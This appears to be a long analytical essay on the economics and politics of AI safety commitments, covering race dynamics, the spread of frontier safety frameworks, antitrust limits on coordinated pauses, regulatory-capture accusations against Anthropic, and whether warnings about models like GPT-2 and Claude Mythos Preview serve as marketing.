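A careful company can keep up only if it doesn't lose too much business by being careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate" (quoted in Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

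Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both take care and 1 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it earns 4 and its careful rival earns nothing. Whatever the other does, each company earns more by hurrying, so both hurry and earn 1. Askell and her colleagues listed changes that would make cooperation more likely. Companies could trust each other more, gain more when both take care, or lose more when both hurry. They could also lose less when only their rival hurries, or gain less when only they do.

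Customers might change the outcome without any agreement. If they pay any careful company 2 extra, it earns 5 when its rival is careful and 2 when its rival is hasty. Hurrying would earn it only 4 and 1 in those cases, so both companies take care. But customers may pay extra only to a company that is more careful than its rival. Two careful companies then get no extra and earn 3 each, and either could earn 4 by hurrying. The stable result is one careful company and one hasty one, each with its own customers, and standards stop rising. A race to the top therefore requires customers to leave a company that falls behind, and in this example their leaving has to reduce its earnings by more than 1.

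Karnofsky doubts that frontier developers are in this kind of dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". Such a company prefers that everyone hurry, so it has no reason to agree to slow down together. His version of the race to the top is therefore modest. He looks for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and expects practices to spread when they burden companies little.

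### A model of the market

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how much companies would spend on safety if profit were their only motive. In its setup, one provider owns a language model, and two or more firms use it in competing products. The paper's example is travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much further safety training to do for its own product and, finally, how much to sell. In the basic version, only the firms lose money when the model misbehaves, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

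Accidents become rarer with more training, at a diminishing rate. Unless the provider has already gone further, each firm tops up the model's safety to the level

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

b is the accident cost that training can reduce, β is how quickly training reduces it, and λ is the price of a unit of training. A measures how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise.

Competition affects how much firms invest in safety in two ways. A firm with fewer accidents takes sales from its rivals, so each firm invests more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But competition also shrinks each firm's sales, so it gains less from a safer product. Putting illustrative numbers into Tsoy's formulas shows both effects. With five firms selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical products) and β set to 1, each firm aims for about 1.9 times the safety level that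 would maximise the industry's profit. That is still about 20 percent below the level each would choose if there were only two firms.

The provider may invest too little in safety even by the industry's own standard, because it pays for all of its safety training but gets only part of the benefit through bargaining. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. This collective action problem remains even though everyone in the market wants a safer product.

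Penalties help if training can prevent the accidents that trigger them. With β at 1, quadrupling b doubles the level each firm aims for. A charge that training cannot avoid has the opposite effect, because it makes the business less profitable. Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, since the provider passes the cost on. In the model, minimum standards never reduce safety investment if enforcement is perfect, but very strict ones can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to do without the technology.

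This supports Dario Amodei's claim that businesses will pay for models that make fewer mistakes. It gives much less support to the idea of a race to the top, which concerns rivalry between providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Tsoy discusses that rivalry only in an appendix, and suggests that adding providers would lower their fees but leave investment in safety unchanged. Tsoy also assumes that safety training never makes a product less useful, and excludes catastrophic risks.

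That last exclusion matters because the safeguards against catastrophe are often the ones customers like least. Anthropic filters its models' inputs and outputs to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky counts these filters as a partial success of the scaling policy, and says the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like that policy. He also describes staff dealing with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and with others who wanted exemptions. Few customers would have asked for such filters, and the pressure to build them came from a target the company had set itself. A later section covers what customers do reward.

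### How the frameworks spread

The best evidence that companies copy each other's safety commitments is the spread of frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the May 2025 edition, it said it hoped to provide a prototype for other companies. Karnofsky calls promises of this kind, which tie safeguards to capabilities, if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents his case that they can prepare companies for dangers that models don't yet pose, without slowing development unnecessarily.

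OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated each model from low to critical in four areas of risk and ruled out releasing a model that still rated high after safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024 and defined "critical capability levels" that would call for stronger protection. Anthropic (2026) says that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. That is fair for OpenAI but less accurate for Google DeepMind, which took eight months.

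Later that May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

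Meta and Microsoft published safety frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a draft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, eleven companies have adopted frameworks since Anthropic's first.

### Imitation, governments and shared staff

Anthropic came first and others followed, but that order of events is compatible with several causes.

Governments account for much of the later spread. Meta, Microsoft and xAI went more than sixteen months without following Anthropic's example, then all published in the month of the Seoul deadline. A company copying a successful competitor would have had no reason to wait for a summit. Governments may have influenced OpenAI as well. In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and scaling policies were among the practices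 it recommended. The blog essay *Two Anthropics* suggests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have developed their frameworks in parallel with Anthropic under similar regulatory pressure. It offers little evidence, though the dates are consistent with this.

The frameworks also share an origin outside the companies. Karnofsky recounts that in 2023 he worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to develop and pitch the idea of scaling policies. If several companies heard the same pitch, their policies would resemble one another even if none had read Anthropic's. Some people also moved between the companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025. Shared staff and advisers help to explain why the documents look alike, but not why companies with fewer such ties published when they did.

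Anthropic's example probably still mattered. Officials who wanted companies to adopt a safety framework could point to one that a working company had already accepted, which made it harder for others to call the idea impractical. But the record doesn't show that Anthropic's scaling policy drew customers away from OpenAI, or that OpenAI wrote its own to win them back. In September 2023, Anthropic had been selling Claude for six months and was much smaller than OpenAI. The frameworks show that a safety practice can spread quickly through the industry, but the spread looks more like the result of diplomacy and peer pressure than of competition for business.

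### Form and substance

A rival can copy a framework's headings and leave out the parts that would cost it money. In the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy, Anthropic replaced its pause pledge with Risk Reports, which assess how dangerous its models are, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for making them safer. Karnofsky accepts that the policy doesn't force a company to make either document good. But he argues that outsiders can compare the documents that different companies produce, so a thorough report from Anthropic puts pressure on the others. He adds that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

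The reply is reasonable, but comparing such documents takes work. Simula's researchers had to read well past the summary of Anthropic's system card to find the declines in safety it disclosed. Few customers will do the same with a dozen risk reports. The pressure Karnofsky describes is more likely to come from specialists, journalists and regulators, who can embarrass a company but usually buy little from it.

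Imitation can also lower standards. GovAI worries that rivals will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Karnofsky thinks little was lost, because he doesn't believe that any frontier developer would have paused for long because of such a policy. But if he is right, the earlier success also meant less, because the eleven companies that followed Anthropic were copying a policy whose most demanding promise, if they copied it at all, would not have held.

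### From norm to law

Anthropic points to laws in California and New York, and to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, as evidence that voluntary frameworks helped shape binding rules. All of them require large developers to write and publish a framework. Karnofsky says such requirements make up a substantial part of much of the most promising regulation that has passed or nearly passed. But he doesn't think lawmakers have come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a practice would slow the industry down. Practices that companies already follow with little burden therefore have a good chance of becoming law, but the most burdensome safeguards are not among them.

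Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds, the company could adopt the required safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade governments and rivals to do the same. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory studies are slower, and more powerful models have come out by the time they finish. Anthropic also says that federal policy has moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that the company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

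Companies that can't afford an expensive safeguard alone might agree to adopt it together, but antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output, regardless of any benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead applies these rules to four ways of pausing AI development that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

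| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when any party's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Considerable, because a court may treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Each company hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help the companies' case |
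| A law requires it | None |

A company that copies a rival's published framework is acting alone, so the race to the top can continue to some extent without legal trouble. But the industry-wide slowdown that Dario Amodei urged in September 2026 would carry considerable legal risk if companies arranged it by contract (see table). In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks that keeping even this promise could amount to an unlawful agreement, because the other project would presumably have to consent to the help.

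Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause, which the law obstructs, was never a core goal of scaling policies, so he wasn't counting on one. The law has not stopped companies from testing each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models, but only those already public.

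## The case that safety messaging is a strategy for shaping regulation

Anthropic counts it as a success when a practice it adopted voluntarily becomes law. Some critics think the company is getting its own practices written into rules that will hurt its competitors. Others make nearly the opposite complaint, that AI companies adopt voluntary practices to prevent laws from being passed. People often call both accusations regulatory capture, although a company would lobby for burdensome rules to keep rivals out and against them to avoid being regulated.

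### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and benefit most from it. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) Stigler thought that a powerful industry would usually rather have the state keep newcomers out than give it cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

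An industry can also use regulation to hold back a substitute. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, and where railway hauls were too long for trucks to compete well. But states also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, which is consistent with concern about road damage.

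Stigler took from Mancur Olson the idea that a small group of producers organises more easily than a large number of consumers (ProMarket, 2021). According to another ProMarket essay, Stigler's phrase "as a rule" is an overstatement. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes Sam Peltzman's more moderate version, that even a rule that does good on balance can favour big companies. For example, large drug makers can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe than small innovators can, and many small American banks disappeared after the financial reforms of 2010.

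A company can gain from regulation without controlling the regulator, by supporting a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) treats such rules as one case of a broader strategy of raising competitors' costs. *Raising rivals' fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) credits that paper with the first formal model of the strategy. The strategy is more credible than a price war because it is profitable immediately and works even if every rival survives. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost of serving each customer and $3 to its rivals' cost, and prices rise by $2 as a result. The large company earns $1 more per customer, and gains overall if few customers leave.

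A rule that costs every company the same amount can drive small rivals out of business. Imagine a large AI company that makes $2 billion a year in profit and three small ones that make $15 million each. A new rule requires every company to run a safety team, hire auditors and file reports, which costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. The large company loses 1 percent of its profit. The small ones would each go from a $15 million profit to a $5 million loss, so they close. If the large company takes over their customers and earns the same profit on them, it gains $45 million a year, which is $25 million more than it spends on compliance. With only one small rival, it would gain $15 million and end up $5 million worse off. A large company therefore has a commercial reason to seek such a rule only if the profit it gains from its rivals' customers is greater than its own compliance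 costs.

An exemption for small companies removes that gain, because all three survive and the large company is $20 million poorer. But the exemption doesn't help a medium-sized company just above the threshold, which would lose two thirds of a $30 million profit. Costs may also differ among large companies. One that already has the team and the auditors might pay only $2 million more, while a rival of the same size that has neither pays the full $20 million.

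Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule can win political support both from people who think it is morally right and from people who profit from it. His example was laws that restrict alcohol sales, such as bans on Sunday sales. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers because their illegal trade did better when legal sellers had to close. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle says that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses, and that a well-designed rule can do this while seeming to serve only the public. The coalition needs sincere moral supporters, because lawmakers can't defend a rule by saying that it helps bootleggers. So the theory could hold even if most people who campaign for AI safety are completely sincere.

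### The charge against Anthropic

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's scheme to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who honestly believe that AI is dangerous, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI suppliers from start-ups and open-source competition. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation against Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, saying they were attempting regulatory capture through massive lobbying. He also told scientists who warned about AI that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research.

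Advocates of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a particular reason to worry about rules written for companies that run models on their own computers. A developer that has given its model away can't filter what users ask it or withdraw it later, so such rules could amount to a ban on open models, even if no lawmaker intended that.

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, another venture capitalist, who was then President Trump's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible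 for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. 404 Media says that many of the industry's critics would agree that such warnings are self-serving, but that the argument would be more convincing from someone who did not work for the president.

Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and he said the company had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of them. He said the company had supported a state law because Congress was slow, but would still prefer a single federal standard.

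The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden start-ups with compliance costs, because a company with that aim would have opposed it. Stigler might not have been surprised by the exemption, since he observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. His example was the American oil import quotas in 1959, which let the smallest refineries import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. The cost of training a frontier model also weakens the charge, because a start-up that can raise a billion dollars for chips is unlikely to give up over a $20 million compliance bill.

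But a revenue threshold does not exempt rivals of Anthropic's own size. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework since 2023, so a law requiring one meant little extra work for Anthropic and more for any large rival that had done less. Amodei's proposals of July 2026 are harder to defend against the charge of regulatory capture. Quartz (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. A start-up would therefore lose its exemption once its models became capable enough. He also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. His stated reason was that distillation gives China the capabilities of American models, but the measure would also protect Anthropic from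 cheaper imitators.

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks, by then out of government, repeated his accusation. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models but dealt with their specific risks (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues for approval while China imposed no such limits.

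An approval queue could hurt a newcomer more than an established company, which can keep selling its last approved model. A newcomer that spends $10 million a month would spend $60 million during a six-month wait before selling anything. But if only the most capable models have to queue, the delay falls mainly on the leading companies.

Kahn compares AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is slightly too favorable to regulation, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But it illustrates Peltzman's point that an advantage for large firms is a drawback to weigh against a rule's benefits, not proof that the rule is bad.

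### Virtue that keeps rules away

Forestalling regulation means acting voluntarily so that lawmakers impose less. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of why companies cut pollution without being told to. In their model, companies first decide how much to do voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to pay the cost of informing itself, organising and lobbying for a law. Call the value of a law to the public B, the value of the companies' voluntary measures V, and the cost of political organising F. The public organises only if

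B − V > F

Companies that want to prevent a law therefore offer voluntary measures worth B − F, the law's benefit to the public minus the cost of organising, and no more. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and organising would cost 60. If companies do nothing, the public organises and ends up 40 better off. If they volunteer measures worth 40, a law would add only 60, which just covers the cost of organising, so the public does not organise. If the law would have cost companies 80 and the voluntary measures cost them 30, they save 50.

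The public loses nothing here, since it gets 40 either way. Maxwell and his colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the cost of political campaigning is included. Evidence that a company acted to forestall a law therefore does not prove that it harmed anyone.

The model also implies that companies make more voluntary effort when the political threat is greater. If organising cost 80 instead of 60, companies would need to offer only 20, and at 100 they would not need to offer anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases more where the threat was greater.

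AI companies can forestall regulation with less real effort than polluters could, because outsiders have much more trouble judging how safe their practices are. American factories had to report their toxic releases, so people could check whether companies were cutting them. Safety-washing could therefore turn a fair bargain into a bad one for the public. If the public believes that a pledge is worth 40 when it is worth 10, the pledge still prevents the law, and the public ends up 30 worse off than if it had organised.

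Engineering choices, like pledges, can influence the law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) use a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing networks were undermining copyright. An avoidance mechanism puts conduct beyond the reach of an existing law. In 2021, for example, Google told the European Union that privacy-protecting techniques would make it impossible to prove that some AI systems met the proposed rules on training data. A change mechanism influences what future law will require. Yew and Judge count open-source releases, safety tests and alignment techniques as change mechanisms, and compare them to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

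Their most detailed case on AI safety is about evaluations, the tests companies use to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. A frontier safety framework works only if the tests that trigger its safeguards are reliable, so companies describe these tests as rigorous. Anthropic says they provide "strong evidence" about a model's skills, and OpenAI calls its tests "science-backed". In policy debates, however, the same companies stress that the science is immature. OpenAI did so in 2023 in response to a US government request for comments. In a 2024 letter on an earlier and stricter Californian bill, Amodei called the young state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

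Yew and Judge see a loop in the companies' safety messaging. Companies say that their tests are rigorous enough for the public to rely on voluntary frameworks, but also that the science is young, so lawmakers should wait and fund more research. That research then makes the tests look more authoritative, which strengthens the case for voluntary frameworks. Companies also pay for some of the research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to a fund that gives grants to independent safety researchers, and Meta has awarded grants to university staff who design tests. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models too, but it often doesn't publish the results or say whether a company acted on them.

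Both statements about the tests can be true, because a company may reasonably use an imperfect test when the alternative is no test, yet think it too crude for a statute that would take years to amend. Anthropic's biology tests later became unable to show that the risk was either low or high, which suggests that the science really was immature. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail to work or that companies adopt them in bad faith. They also do not show that any lawmaker changed course because of the argument about immature science. Their case is strongest as a warning about timing. Researchers can always improve a test, so companies can keep arguing that it is too early to legislate unless someone specifies what evidence would be enough.

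The analysis also applies to those who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked California to make exceptions for open models. Meta calls its Llama models open-source, though critics dispute the label. The label matters more once a law gives open-source developers lighter duties.

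### Why a developer might want a binding rule

Companies may also want regulation because it solves a problem between them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them. The two then agree how to share the revenue. The developer brings the model up to some level of safety, and the specialist either improves it further and sells it or walks away. If the specialist walks away, neither earns anything.

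In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality, and revenue rises with it. The two payoffs are

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

β₀ is the level of safety at which the developer hands the model over, and β₁ is the level of the finished product. The developer's share of revenue is δ, and r is the revenue from each unit of safety. c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company, and the squared terms mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

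If r and both costs are 1 and the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, then with no rule each adds 0.25 to safety and the finished product reaches 0.50. If the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeded, the developer can contribute nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist. Without the rule, a developer that contributed nothing would have had a product at 0.25 and a payoff of only 0.125. With the rule, the specialist must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market, and it earns just enough to stay. Safety falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49, and almost all the profit moves to the developer.

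| Rule | Safety when the developer hands over | Safety of the finished product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, for any split that gives both companies something, there is a weak rule on the specialist that backfires. A rule can't backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the product would have had without it.

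Requiring more from both companies doubles the product's safety and increases what each earns. An informal agreement wouldn't achieve this. If the developer raised safety to 0.50 first and trusted the specialist to raise it to 1, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. It would then earn about 0.313 and the developer only 0.125, less than the developer earns with no agreement. A binding rule prevents the specialist from stopping early. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

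The model has only one developer, so we can't use it to work out whether Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from a rule that bound them both. But two rivals that each hurry because the other might are in a similar position, and each could sincerely prefer a law that made both take care. The model also leaves out harm to anyone other than the two companies in it, and it assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. A rule against catastrophic misuse might bring in no extra revenue, which would give a developer much less reason to ask for it.

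On these figures, a developer also has a selfish reason to say that governments should regulate the uses of AI and not general-purpose models. Under the weak rule on specialists, it does no safety work and earns nearly as much as under the strict rule on both (0.245 against 0.250).

### What each theory predicts

Each account implies a different lobbying record.

| Aim | What the company would support | What it would oppose | What would count against this explanation |
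|---|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Binding rules that it can meet more cheaply than its rivals | Exemptions for the rivals it fears | It asks for those exemptions |
| Forestalling regulation | Voluntary codes, or a light law in place of a heavier one | Inspections, penalties and mandatory safeguards | It backs a demanding law when it faced no real threat of a stricter one |
| Binding itself along with its rivals | Rules that require every leading developer to do more than it does now | Rules that bind it alone | It supports only what it already does |

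A company's motives are hardest to infer when it endorses a light law. If the law requires safety frameworks, the company may hope to burden a rival that has a poor one, or to satisfy lawmakers who would otherwise demand more. It may also believe that a modest law is the best it can get. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits all of these explanations, so its position on stricter rules is more informative, particularly on rules that would require it to change its practices. A company's aims can also differ between rules. It might try to prevent a licensing scheme in one country while supporting rules in another that burden its competitors.

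A company can also sincerely want a rule that benefits it. If its founders believe that advanced AI is dangerous, they will probably build safeguards early, and a later law requiring safeguards will cost them less than it costs their rivals. A cynical company that had built the same safeguards to gain an advantage would support the same law. In Yandle's account of Baptists and bootleggers, the two motives belonged to different people. When one company has both, its lobbying can show which is stronger only if a rule would reduce the danger but hurt that company more than its competitors. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down could be such a test, depending on the terms. If every developer slowed equally, the leaders would keep their lead, but if only developers of the most capable models had to slow down, Anthropic's rivals would have time to catch up.

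## The case that safety claims are marketing and give way under competition

Safety commitments can raise rivals' standards or influence lawmakers only if they last long enough. Sceptics doubt that they will. They think safety claims help a company sell its products, and that the company drops any commitment that starts to lose it business.

### The profit-maximiser argument

Critics who were themselves worried about AI developed this argument in 2024, when they urged others to think of the leading developers as corporations and stop calling them labs. They said that training frontier models takes enormous amounts of outside capital, and that the investors and computing suppliers who provide it want the highest return available and can back a rival if they don't get it. They argued that only companies that maximise profit therefore stay at the frontier, and that such companies will drop an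 internal safety policy once it becomes inconvenient, because nobody outside can enforce it.

The premise about capital is true of the independent developers. Observer reports that Anthropic rents data centres in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. OpenAI has projected as much as $600 billion in computing costs by 2030, and Anthropic expects to spend about a third of that. The premise fits Google, Meta and Microsoft less well because they can pay for training with profits from other businesses, although they also have stockholders to satisfy.

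The critics' main evidence for the power of investors is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman as chief executive, Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, and he was reinstated within five days. Microsoft had leverage because it supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer would have mattered much less if they had been content to stay.

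Anthropic's investors have less power than the argument assumes, because its founders control enough votes to keep their jobs and the cash from its share sale would probably cover a missed funding round. Its suppliers have more power. Anthropic depends on SpaceX for some of its computers, and SpaceX absorbed a rival, xAI, in 2026. Companies also have to commit to computing capacity well in advance, as Daniela Amodei explained in June. During a three-month pause, Anthropic would still owe SpaceX $3.75 billion. It could use the computers to run its existing models, but customers might leave for newer ones.

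The claim that only profit-maximisers survive is the weakest part of the argument, because investors can insist on a good return without insisting on the highest possible one. Suppose they will fund a company only if it earns $10 billion a year. A company that could earn $13 billion can spend $3 billion on safeguards that no customer wants. If a less careful rival takes enough business to cut that potential profit to $11 billion, the company can spend only $1 billion on them. Competition does reduce the money available for such safeguards, as the critics say, but it has to be very severe before none is left.

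Anthropic gave up Pentagon work in 2026 that OpenAI then took on, yet in June investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at roughly $900 billion. Defenders of the marketing argument could say that giving up the work was good business because it pleased Anthropic's staff and customers, and they may be right. But if every sacrifice counts as an investment in reputation, no action could show that a company wasn't maximising profit.

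The critics' prediction about internal policies has been more accurate. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is the kind of thing they expected. They also pointed out in 2024 that Meta had no safety framework and didn't seem to suffer for it. Meta published one in February 2025, so outside pressure can at least get a company to publish a framework. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though developers can still rewrite them.

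The critics thought technical safety research at these companies was still worth doing, because models that are more predictable and better at following instructions are also better products. But they distrusted the companies' governance structures, scaling policies and policy teams, and wanted people to treat the policy teams' proposals like any other industry's lobbying.

### Danger as advertising

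A more specific charge is that warning people about a product is a way of boasting about it. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to chosen customers. But Anthropic had offered participants in its restricted programme up to $100 million of free use. Altman is not a neutral judge, since he runs a competitor, OpenAI, whose own cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, also gives users different levels of access.

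A company's warning that its model is dangerous can work as an advertisement, because dangerous skills and valuable ones are often the same. A model that can find a flaw in an operating system and write code to exploit it can also help customers find and repair flaws in their own software. Anyone who believes the warning therefore learns that the model is excellent at programming. The warning may be more persuasive than ordinary advertising because the company seems reluctant to sell.

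If a warning is good marketing, that is a reason to ignore it and rely on tests, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

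Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of stirring up fear to get publicity and complained that nobody could check its claims without access to the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of computing, which suggested that a determined propagandist could have done the same.

Outside researchers found that the model could write convincing text, but that delaying the full version held back less than it seemed to. In a survey by Cornell University researchers working with OpenAI, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already released in August. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

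GPT-2 wasn't for sale, so any commercial benefit was indirect. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, but it's impossible to say how much the publicity influenced the investment. OpenAI's caution about releasing models didn't extend to building them. The journalist Karen Hao recounts in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to scale up language models as fast as possible while delaying their release.

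### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic gave a more specific reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing*, which Anthropic published on 7 April 2026, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn such flaws into working attacks and chain them together. About 50 organisations had access at first.

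Critics compared the decision with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Some called it marketing, and others suspected that Anthropic was short of computers. The second suspicion is plausible, since Daniela Amodei said in June that she would rather have slightly more demand than Anthropic could serve than pay for computers it couldn't use, and restricting an expensive model suits a company in that position. Anthropic could still have been right about the danger, even if it was short of computers.

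Other critics challenged the evidence. In a test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview turned flaws into working attacks 72 percent of the time, against 1 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that the test left out critical parts of the browser's defences. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* adds that Opus 4.6 had already found the 50 kinds of crash that Mythos Preview started from, and calls the security story "ALL marketing". These objections show that the test is weak evidence of an ability to break into a real, fully defended browser, but they don't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.6.

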